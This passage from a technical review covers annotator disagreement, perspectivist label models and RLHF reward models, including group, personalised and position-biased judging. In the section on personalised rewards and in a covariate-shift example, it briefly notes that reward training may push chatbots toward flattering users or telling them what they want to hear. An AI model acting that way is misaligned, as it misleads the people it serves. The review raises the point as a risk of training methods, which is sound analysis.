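The vector vₐ is the same for everything the annotator labels, but its weight α depends on the text, so an annotator's habits can matter more for some texts than for others. A second, optional vector is the average of learned vectors for the labels the annotator gave to other examples. Together, the two vectors add less than 1% to the size of the model. Writing the annotator's ID next to the text instead worked badly with the small language models in this study. On a sentiment dataset, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 47.1% to 39.2%.

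Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, use adapters, which are small trainable additions to a network whose original weights stay fixed. An adapter changes a layer's weights W to W + BA, where B and A are two narrow matrices. A 768 by 768 layer has 589,824 weights, but if B has two columns and A has two rows, together they have only 3,072. Separate adapters for 819 annotators would still require about 540 million weights across all layers. Ignatev and colleagues instead train a hypernetwork, a second network that generates B and A from an annotator's ID and a layer's number. It has about 5.6 million trainable weights, compared with about 125 million for earlier methods that retrain the whole model.

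The hypernetwork was smaller, but its accuracy was mixed. Its average F1 per annotator was higher than that of an earlier embedding method on two sets of offensive tweets (70.2 versus 69.7 on one and 73.8 versus 71.1 on the other). On irony it scored 53.2, below both the embedding method's 59.7 and the 58.6 of an ordinary model trained on majority votes. It also ran about 16 times more slowly than an ordinary classifier.

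A large language model can predict an annotator's labels without a component trained for that person. The developer puts some of the annotator's past labels in the prompt, followed by the new text, and asks for that annotator's label. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that this method predicts individual labels effectively and that averaging the predictions gives competitive soft labels.

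### Why new annotators are still a problem

Because all these designs include the annotator in the input, annotator-pool shift becomes covariate shift over people. The developer can then predict the labels of a new pool by changing the shares in the pool formula:

P_new(y|x) = Σₐ w_new(a) P(y|x, a)

In the earlier example, strict annotators called a comment offensive 90% of the time and lenient ones 20%. A model that has learned both rules needs no labels from a pool with equal numbers of each to predict that its annotators will call the comment offensive 55% of the time.

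The model can help people who contributed no training labels only if they resemble an annotator in the training data. Suppose the model mispredicts 5% of one annotator's labels, and a newcomer would agree with that annotator on 90% of examples. Using the model's predictions for that annotator then gives at most 15% error for the newcomer. But the developer needs some information about the newcomer to find a similar annotator.

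A model may also predict a known annotator's labels poorly on unfamiliar material. Ren and colleagues' 23 annotators worked in clusters, some of which had few or no tweets in common. Covariate shift here concerns pairs of people and texts, so predicting an annotator's view of a topic they never labelled is extrapolation too.

Deng and colleagues tested the same method on known and new annotators. The table gives BERT's accuracy on individual labels, with and without the annotator vector.

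| Dataset | Known annotators, text only | Known annotators, with vector | New annotators, text only | New annotators, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Emotions | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Textual inference | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 60.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

The vector improved accuracy on every dataset for known annotators, by up to 13 points, and reduced it on every dataset for new ones. Using both vectors widened this gap on sentiment, raising accuracy by 17.5 points for known annotators and lowering it by 6 for new ones. Deng and colleagues fairly describe the loss as minimal on four of the five datasets, but new annotators got none of the benefit. A new annotator's vector is untrained, so it probably adds only noise.

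### Do demographic data help?

Age, gender, race and education can be known for new annotators as well as existing ones, so a model could in principle use them to predict newcomers' ratings from those of similar annotators. *Beyond Demographics* tests this with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 American annotators on five tasks, including offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. It compares versions of Llama 3 8B, a language model much larger than BERT, trained on the text alone, the text with the four attributes, the text with the annotator's ID, and the text with both.

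When the test contained new texts rated by known annotators, the attributes improved predictions, but the ID improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID alone. When the test contained new annotators, the attributes and the ID each gave at most a negligible gain over the text alone, even though the training data could include other people's ratings of the same texts.

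The gain for known annotators came mostly from people with a unique combination of attributes. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her. For annotators whose combination was common, the attributes gave no consistent or substantial gain. The model had therefore learned to recognise individuals but had learned very little about how demographic groups label.

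Other studies have reached different conclusions about the value of demographic data. A 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, which *Beyond Demographics* discusses, found that demographic data improved predictions, while using annotator IDs gave worse predictions than using the text alone. The difference may depend on the dataset and the design of the model. *Beyond Demographics* also covers only four attributes, and Sap and colleagues' work on toxicity suggests that annotators' beliefs may be more informative.

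Asking a language model to play a demographic role risks stereotyping. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 descriptions based on the real annotators of two datasets. On tweets about Brexit, agreement was 0.35 among the human annotators, on a scale similar to kappa, and 0.58 to 0.81 among the model's personas, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. On abusive conversations with chatbots, agreement was 0.65 among the human annotators and 0.60 to 0.91 among the personas.

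The personas also failed to match the people they described. On the Brexit tweets, the labels from a "male Muslim migrant" persona resembled those of two annotators from the comparison group of researchers with a Western background. A developer who used these personas in place of a missing group would have underestimated how much people disagree. Llama 2 is an old model, though, and newer ones may do better.

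### The LeWiDi 2025 competition

LeWiDi, short for Learning with Disagreements, is a series of competitions for models that learn from annotators' separate labels. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. It used four datasets:

- **Sarcasm:** 7,036 English responses, which 872 annotators rated from 1 to 6.
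- **Irony:** 18,778 social media exchanges in nine languages, with yes-or-no labels from 506 annotators.
- **Paraphrase:** 500 pairs of questions, which the same four annotators rated from −5 to 5 for similarity of meaning.
- **Inference:** the 500 sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI*, also with four annotators.

The organisers scored systems in two ways. In the perspectivist evaluation, systems predicted each annotator's label. The score for irony and inference was the error rate. For the other two, it was the average distance from the annotator's actual rating, as a share of the scale. In the soft-label evaluation, systems predicted the distribution of labels, and the score was the distance from the actual distribution. The table gives both scores, perspectivist first, for the three leading systems. Lower is better for both.

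| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156; 0.746 | 0.289; 0.422 | 0.119; 1.200 | 0.270; 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172; 0.792 | 0.300; 0.469 | 0.134; 1.120 | 0.228; 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.228; 0.835 | 0.319; 0.447 | 0.080; 0.983 | 0.124; 0.233 |
| Always the most frequent answer | 0.239; 1.170 | 0.316; 0.518 | 0.362; 3.231 | 0.345; 0.595 |

Opt-ICL, the overall winner, was a language model trained on more than 40 datasets in which annotators often disagreed, and then on each competition dataset. Its prompts included as many of an annotator's past labels as possible, while DeMeVa used about ten per annotator. Another entry, twinhter, was a BERT-based model trained on pairs of texts and annotators.

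The three systems beat the simple baseline by wide margins on the paraphrase and inference datasets. In these datasets, each annotator labelled nearly every item and explained their answers in writing. All three systems used these explanations, which few annotation projects collect.

On irony, the winner reduced the error rate only from 31.6% to 28.9%, and no other system was significantly better than always giving the most frequent answer. The organisers suggest that the large number of annotators made this dataset difficult. But the sarcasm dataset had even more annotators and fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with 186 for irony), and Opt-ICL reduced the error there by about a third. The irony dataset's nine languages may be part of the explanation.

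All three leading systems produced their soft labels by combining predictions for individual annotators. But a system can also predict the spread of labels well without annotator information. PromotionGo, which used none, scored 0.428 on the soft-label evaluation for irony, a statistical tie with Opt-ICL's 0.422.

The teams' own tests broadly support *Beyond Demographics*. Opt-ICL gained a lot from annotators' past labels and almost nothing from demographic data, although another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model. Every annotator in the test sets had also appeared in training, so the competition did not measure how well any system would predict new annotators' labels.

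### Learning a newcomer's standard from a few labels

A developer can ask a new annotator to label a few examples and use the answers to find similar annotators. Suppose half the known annotators are strict and call borderline comments offensive 90% of the time, while the other half are lenient and do so 20% of the time. A new annotator labels three borderline comments and calls one offensive. The likelihood of these answers is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.009, for a strict annotator and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.128, for a lenient one. The new annotator therefore has a 93% chance of being lenient, and the predicted chance that they will call the next borderline comment offensive falls from 55% to 25%.

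Three labels were enough because known annotators disagree about these comments. Labels for obvious insults would not have helped distinguish the two types, since both label them the same way. The calculation assumes that the new annotator belongs to one of the known types. Someone who is strict about insults and lenient about dialect would get a confident prediction that is wrong for some comments.

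DeMeVa's results give some evidence that a few labels per annotator can be enough in practice. Its language model learned about each annotator only from the prompt, so in that respect every annotator was new to it. With about ten examples, it clearly beat the baseline on three of the four datasets, but not on irony. However, DeMeVa could choose these examples from all of an annotator's training labels, and a selection balanced across the possible labels worked more consistently than a random one. It could not make such a selection for a new annotator who had labelled only ten texts.

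Ren and colleagues also point to a 2024 method by Golazizian and colleagues, which aims to reduce annotation costs by training on many annotators and adapting to new ones from a few examples. Ignatev and colleagues' hypernetwork cannot make predictions for an unknown annotator ID, so they suggest borrowing the most similar known annotator's adapter or using a model trained without annotator information. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how much they agree. Each group has more data than a single annotator, but grouping discards the differences within it.

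### Whose labels are hardest to predict?

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* compares 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. For each annotator, it measures how often other people labelled the same texts differently and what share of the texts the annotator left unlabelled. It then tests whether either measure is associated with larger prediction errors.

Annotators who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the error by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), where the error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the scale's range. For a model that answers yes or no, this would mean 2.5 more mistakes per hundred labels. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

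The measure does not distinguish people with unusual standards from careless ones. An annotator who clicks at random will often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict random clicks. So the result does not show how much of the extra error falls on people with a consistent minority view.

Annotators who labelled less were not significantly harder to predict (estimated effect 0.001, interval −0.001 to 0.003). This is surprising, but when a model has few labels from someone, it can rely on what it has learned from everyone else, which works well if that person is typical. The people most at risk of poor predictions are those with unusual views who have also labelled little, and the analysis did not test that combination. It also gave more weight to annotators with more test labels, so the least active people had little influence on the result.

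The researchers made sure that every annotator had at least one label in the training data, because some of the algorithms require it. Their results therefore cover annotators with few labels but not those with none.

### Disputed posts

Muhumuza and colleagues tested separate heads on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. They trained BERT on majority votes, on soft labels, and with a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. The table gives accuracy against the majority label.

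| Posts in the test set | Majority votes | Soft labels | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Annotators disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap | 22.2 points | 22.5 points | 28.1 points |
| Annotators disagreed, majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

Separate heads did worst on disputed posts, especially those the majority called offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training method cannot recover what a majority vote discards, and that developers should change how they collect labels.

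At test time, the researchers averaged the predictions of all 106 heads and compared the result with the majority label, so the experiment doesn't test whether the heads predict individual annotators. They acknowledge that averaging can hide minority views that the heads have learned.

Much of the gap may also be unavoidable. Suppose 60% of a large pool would call a post offensive and 40% hateful. When three people drawn at random from this pool split two to one, the majority label will be "offensive" 60% of the time and "hateful" 40% of the time. A model with perfect information about the pool would always predict "offensive" and would be right on only 60% of such posts. The models' accuracy of 55% to 58% on disputed posts is not far below that.

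Ren and colleagues also averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to predict the merged labels. The version with separate weights was the best at predicting individuals, but it did substantially worse on this task than an ordinary model trained on merged labels. The version with simple biases did about as well as the ordinary model. They think averaging added noise because it included predictions for tweets that the annotators had never seen, often on unfamiliar topics.

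Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) found in *Perspectives in Play* that a majority vote of separate classifiers had a lower F1 than soft-label training on all four datasets. On two of them, however, the vote's scores match those of a model that gives every text the same label.

Separate heads had one advantage on HateXplain, which was lower confidence when they were wrong about posts that some annotators had labelled "hateful" and others "offensive". Average confidence in these errors was 71% for the majority-vote model, 65% for the soft-label model and 50% for the separate heads. A moderation team could use low confidence to send such posts to a person for review.

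### Choosing whose prediction to use

A website must either remove a comment or keep it, so a developer who can predict each annotator's label must still decide whose predictions count. Weighting all annotators equally reproduces the original pool, including its gaps. "Jury Learning" (2022) describes an alternative in which the developer sets the weight of each demographic group when the model makes a decision. In the pool formula, this means choosing w_new(a) deliberately. Others may disagree with the choice, but they can see it and argue about it, which is harder when the weights depend on who happened to sign up for the work.

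Some products don't have to give every user the same verdict. A comment filter could hide a comment from strict readers and show it to lenient ones, and personalised reward models apply the same idea to chatbots' answers. The case for predicting individuals is strongest in these products, because each user keeps supplying labels and so remains a known annotator. *Beyond Demographics* also found that, on texts people disagreed about, models with annotator IDs matched the real spread of ratings more closely than text-only models did.

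A model that predicts each annotator separately needs a lasting record of each person's judgements, which can expose personal information even after names are removed. Deng and colleagues grouped sentiment annotators using vectors derived only from their labels, and the most common demographic characteristics differed between the groups. Ren and colleagues' bias values for individual annotators show which of them tend to see harm or unfairness in a tweet. Similar values computed from labels on political posts could reveal a person's politics.

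*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* suggests that people who share less data are unlikely to get much worse predictions. However, its evidence is a correlation, and the study did not test this by removing anyone's labels and retraining the models.

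## Human preference labels for language models

Chatbot developers use annotators' choices to teach a language model how to answer. An annotator reads a prompt and two or more answers, then picks the best or ranks them. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a numerical score, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Through this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the annotators' preferences shape how the chatbot answers many other people.

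### From choices to a reward

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the annotator chose and y_l the one they rejected. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 if the rejected answer's reward is higher by 2.

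*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that annotators' choices reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer doesn't change the predicted choices, so a single score means nothing by itself.

When developers train the language model, they usually penalise it for moving away from its starting point, because the reward model is imperfect. If the penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by τ, the ideal trained model writes each answer with a probability proportional to

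π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ)

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose it writes two answers equally often, and annotators prefer one of them 76% of the time. That answer's lead in reward is log(0.76/0.24), or 1.15. If τ is 0.5, the trained model writes it ten times as often as the other, or 91% of the time. RLHF can therefore exaggerate a pool's leaning, much as a majority vote does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but uses the same Bradley-Terry formula.

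### One reward for two groups

A single reward function represents all annotators as having the same tastes. Suppose group A prefers a short answer to a detailed one 90% of the time, and group B prefers it 20% of the time. The table shows the result of fitting one reward to both groups, again with τ at 0.5 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often.

| Group A's share of the pool | Votes for the short answer | Short answer's lead in reward | Short answers after training |
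|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | +1.15 | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 60% |
| 20% | 34% | −0.66 | 21% |

Which annotators the developer hires determines which answer most users see. None of the fitted leads matches either group's own lead, which is +2.20 for A and −1.39 for B. The fitted lead also differs from the weighted average of the groups' leads. With 80% of the pool in group A, the fitted lead is 1.15 and the weighted average is 1.48.

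Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that no method can always recover the average reward from such data, even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited comparisons. Suppose 60% of votes favour the short answer. If both annotators choose it 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.41 higher than the other answer's. If one annotator chooses it 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, the difference is 2.76. These cases can't be told apart unless the dataset records who cast each vote.

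Some methods give each annotator a reliability β, so that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ becomes σ(β(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))). A higher β means the annotator follows the shared reward more consistently. But as long as β is positive, the model assumes that all annotators rank the answers in the same order. If most of the pool belongs to group A, the method will treat annotators from group B as unreliable, as Dawid and Skene's model does with a minority.

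### New answers and new users

A reward model can fail because the trained language model writes answers unlike those the annotators compared. It can also fail because users disagree with the annotators about the same answers. These two problems need different remedies, although researchers often discuss both as distribution shift.

A change in the answers is a covariate shift. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the average error it can cause:

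average error in use ≤ C √L

L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of answers it was trained on. C is the square root of the average squared importance weight. Suppose flattering answers made up 2% of the answers annotators compared but make up half of what the trained model writes. Flattering answers then have a weight of 25 and other answers have a weight of 0.51, so C is about 3.6. A typical error of 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1 could then become an average error of up to 0.36.

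Developers can reduce this problem by strengthening the penalty or asking annotators to compare the newer model's answers. Neither step helps when users' tastes differ from the annotators', which is an annotator-pool shift. If group A provides all the labels and group B uses the chatbot, the reward model can predict A's choices perfectly and still favour the answer that B usually rejects. Tang and colleagues' bound does not capture this error, because it assumes one correct reward for everyone.

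### The InstructGPT test

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with new annotators. They developed InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, with about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors had passed a screening test of how well they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. They ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs.

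The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this annotator-disjoint split until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted 69.6% (± 0.9) of the choices of left-out contractors, compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) for contractors in the training data. The drop of 2.8 points suggests that the reward models depended only slightly on individual contractors' habits.

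Other errors may have hidden some of the difference. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A reward model that always picked the pool's more popular answer would therefore be right about 73% of the time if the disagreement was concentrated in some pairs, and up to 84% if it was spread evenly. The actual reward models could have been close to this maximum or more than ten points below it.

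Ouyang and colleagues also hired annotators who contributed no training data and did not take the screening test, and they strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 as well. But this was an easy comparison, since the original contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time. People can agree that one model is much better and still disagree about two good answers that differ in tone or values.

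Neither test used a very different annotator pool. The five groups had passed the same screening, followed the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room. The unscreened annotators came from the same vendors as the others. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, did not represent everyone who would use the models. Only one annotator labeled most comparisons, so the data rarely showed which choices were disputed.

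### Preferences across countries and groups

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express two opposing values and a balance between them. Their analysis used two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression.

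People differed widely within every country, so hiring a few annotators from each country would not capture the range of tastes. Some of the spread is due to chance, because each person's score on a scale came from only about seven choices. The researchers picked answers to bring out differences in values, so the survey doesn't show how often people would disagree about a typical pair of answers.

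The 21 language models in the study varied much less. Their English answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's scores. This matters for training because annotators can choose only from the answers they see. If a grieving user asks for comfort and every answer is secular, a religious annotator cannot vote for a religious answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that when they sampled four answers independently from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked a model to write four answers together, with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They then tested four methods of adapting models to particular values. All four methods performed poorly with the original answers in PRISM, a preference dataset with answers from 21 models and a demographically balanced group of annotators. The methods performed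 substantially better with the more varied answers, even though a single model had written them. A diverse annotator pool is therefore not enough to adapt models to particular values if the answers are too similar.

Annotators' age may affect preference labels more than the characteristics developers usually consider. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduced HUMAINE, a ranking of chatbots based on people's votes. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A pool of mostly young annotators could therefore favour different chatbots from a pool that matched the population.

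Some of these differences may be noise. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), HUMAINE contains about 174,000 votes on 33 models, but some groups cast few of them. In a subset of 15 models, one ethnic group cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair of models. Rankings based on so few votes would differ somewhat even if all groups had the same tastes.

Text that gets high average ratings can also lack variety. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), annotators from several cultures compared statements of a story's moral. When people had written both statements, annotators tended to prefer the one from their own culture. But in every condition, they preferred statements written by language models to those written by people, even though the models' statements varied less between languages. A reward model trained on these choices could favour polished answers and lose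 the cultural differences that readers also value.

### Annotators' working conditions

The same person might also choose differently under stress. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support and delay practical advice. They set out a plan for an audit but did not measure such an effect.

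If a fraction f of the choices come from annotators under strain, and strain changes their probability of choosing an answer by δ, the pool's probability changes by fδ. With illustrative values of 20% for f and 15 percentage points for δ, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the favoured answer gains a lead of 0.12 in reward. Collecting more choices under the same conditions would not remove this lead, and testing the reward model on other choices by the same pool would not reveal it.

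Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of psychological strain among people who moderate content or label it for safety. Direct evidence about people who compare chatbots' answers is limited. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, a publicly available model, and measure features such as how early each answer offers emotional support. It would test whether those measures are reliable, but not whether stressed annotators caused any differences. To establish the cause, researchers would need records of annotators' working conditions or an experiment that varied those conditions while people judged the same answers.

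### One model as the judge

Developers can also have a language model compare the answers. The model is then the only annotator, so its share in the pool formula is 100%. Collecting millions of comparisons from the same model makes its preferences easier to estimate, but doesn't add any other annotator's preferences to the data.

Some of a model's preferences between answers are unrelated to their quality. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that GPT-4o generally preferred whichever answer came later, while human annotators showed no significant preference based on order. Both tended to choose the longer answer when the lengths differed moderately, but the annotators preferred the shorter one when the difference was very large. None of these tendencies was very pronounced.

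Developers can correct for position bias by showing each pair in both orders. If a model picks the later of two equally good answers 60% of the time, averaging the two orders brings the result back to 50%. Averaging does not correct a preference for a particular style. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how different reward models scored the same answers and found that each slightly favoured answers from the language model it was built from. The effect was statistically significant and did not depend on the preference data used to train the reward model.

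A judge's habits can also enter a new model in more than one way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that GPT-4o wrote some of the example answers used to train Tulu 3 and also rated answers for its later preference training. If a developer then used GPT-4o to evaluate the finished model, a high score could partly reflect habits the two models share. Human annotators from a separate pool would be a more independent test.

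### Reward models on unfamiliar datasets

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models that do well on one preference dataset also do well on others. Three of its datasets concerned helpfulness. People compared the answers in Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. The table gives the accuracy of reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on one dataset's original labels.

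| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Each column uses the same test, and training on a different dataset lowers accuracy on it by 4 to 12 points. The drops therefore aren't only due to some tests being harder.

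The study's main experiment used a smaller model to label the training data for a larger one, which developers might do when human labels are scarce. After training on HelpSteer3, the larger model scored 75.7% on that dataset, compared with 74.0% for the smaller model. On Anthropic Helpful, it scored only 54.4%, little better than guessing. The larger model usually scored higher than the smaller one on other datasets too, but not always. With one training method, it scored 3.3 points higher on a harmlessness dataset and 0.3 points lower on another.

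Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, penalises changes to the model's internal representation of each answer, so that the model keeps more of what it learned before seeing the preference data. Across all the new datasets, models trained normally on the smaller model's labels scored 6.4 points lower on average than a model trained directly on the new dataset. ANCHOR reduced this gap to 5.5 points. Even models trained on the original labels had a gap of 5.2 points, so most of the loss came from changing datasets rather than the smaller model's mistakes.

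The study does not show how much of that loss came from the annotators, because the prompts, answers and instructions also changed. For example, the preferred answers averaged 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. To separate these causes, both annotator pools would have to judge the same pairs of answers.

### Rewards for groups and individuals

Instead of fitting one reward to everyone, a developer can include information about the annotator. Liu and colleagues describe a personalised reward of the form

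r(x, y, a) = vₐᵀ Θ φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) lists features of the prompt and answer, vₐ describes annotator a, and the matrix Θ determines how much people with each characteristic value each feature. In the example of short and detailed answers, a single reward fitted to a pool with 80% of its annotators in group A always favours the short answer. It correctly predicts 90% of A's choices but only 20% of B's. Separate rewards would predict 90% and 80%.

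*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised rewards on the grounds that any average already involves a choice about whose values count. But these rewards have the same difficulty with newcomers as models that predict each annotator separately. Models trained on them may also learn to tell people what they want to hear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which annotators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

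Reward models for whole groups need less information about each user than models for individuals. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adapted a general reward model to PRISM annotators from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. It used the general model to select preferences specific to each country, then compared training on only these with training on all of the country's preferences. The paper warns that very high accuracy on the country-specific preferences could indicate a biased model. Country is also a rough guide to preferences, because people in the same country differed considerably in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

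*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a reward model to state cultural criteria before comparing two answers. The model outperformed its base model by over 10% on average. This approach could help with users whose culture is known, but only if the model's criteria match what those users value.

A worst-group objective still produces one chatbot for everyone, but aims to make it acceptable to the least satisfied group:

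max_π min_g E[r_g(x, y)]

Here r_g is group g's reward, and the average is over answers from language model π. This applies the idea behind group-robust training to people's preferences. The table gives an invented example in which a short answer with optional details is a compromise between the two groups' preferences.

| Answer | Group A's reward | Group B's reward | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
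| Short | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, with optional details | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Detailed | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The worst-group objective selects the compromise. If group A makes up 80% of the pool, maximising the average reward selects the short answer instead (1.6 against 1.44).

However, this result depends on where each group's scale starts. Adding 3 to all of group B's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, because these depend only on differences between rewards. But group A then has the lower reward for every answer, and the worst-group objective selects the short answer. A developer must therefore choose a common reference point, such as each group's average reward for the starting model's answers. This choice is a judgement about fairness, and the preference data do not determine it.

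### Domain-invariant rewards

Developers may have preference labels in one setting and only unlabelled prompts and answers in another. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a method called DIAL for this case. One part of the network learns to predict preferences in the labelled setting. Another part learns to tell the two settings apart, and training adjusts the shared features to make that difficult. The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on the labelled setting and one trained on labels from the new setting.

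| Change of setting | Labelled setting only | DIAL | Labels from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, accuracy | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal to informal writing, accuracy | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset, accuracy | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays, rank correlation | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL improved on the simple baseline in all four settings, although another method did slightly better on essays (0.562). It closed the whole gap for new languages but only a small part of it for essays. Wu and Choudhury also prove a bound on the error in the new setting:

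ε_T(r) ≤ ε_S(r) + ½ K W(S, T)

ε_S and ε_T are the errors in the labelled and new settings. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of prompts and answers, which measures how far one set would have to move to match the other, and K limits how quickly the reward can change. Unlike Ben-David and colleagues' bound, it has no term for a changed labelling rule, because it assumes that the same true reward applies in both settings.

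The language experiment makes the same assumption. Wu and Choudhury machine-translated questions and answers from Reddit, so the "Korean" preferences were those of the original Reddit users. The experiment tests whether a reward model can recognise the same preferences in another language, not whether it can predict what Korean speakers prefer. If two groups judge identical answers differently, W is already zero, so DIAL has nothing to correct.

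### Rewards that withstand duplicates

The choice of answers to compare can change the learned reward even when the annotators stay the same. Procaccia and colleagues study this effect in a standard method for fitting Bradley-Terry rewards, which ranks answers by their average win rate when every pair has equal weight. Suppose 70% of annotators rank an essay first, a paragraph second and a list third, while the other 30% rank a paragraph first, a list second and an essay third.

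The essay wins 70% of its comparisons with the paragraph and 70% with the list, averaging 70%. The paragraph beats the essay 30% of the time and the list 100% of the time, averaging 65%. Adding a second, almost identical list leaves the essay's average at 70% but raises the paragraph's to 77%. The paragraph then gets the highest reward, even though no annotator's preferences have changed and 70% of annotators still prefer the essay to the paragraph.

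Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. If the two lists together get the weight of one answer, the averages return to 70% and 65%. They prove that, with this weighting, adding a near-duplicate has little effect on the rewards, as long as annotators value similar answers similarly and the data reflect the true preferences for every pair.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-duplicates moved art into first place. With the new weights, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the average rewards. The test used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and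 they do not claim to know how often duplicates cause trouble in real datasets. The method also leaves the annotators' shares unchanged, so it cannot correct for a pool whose tastes differ from the users'.
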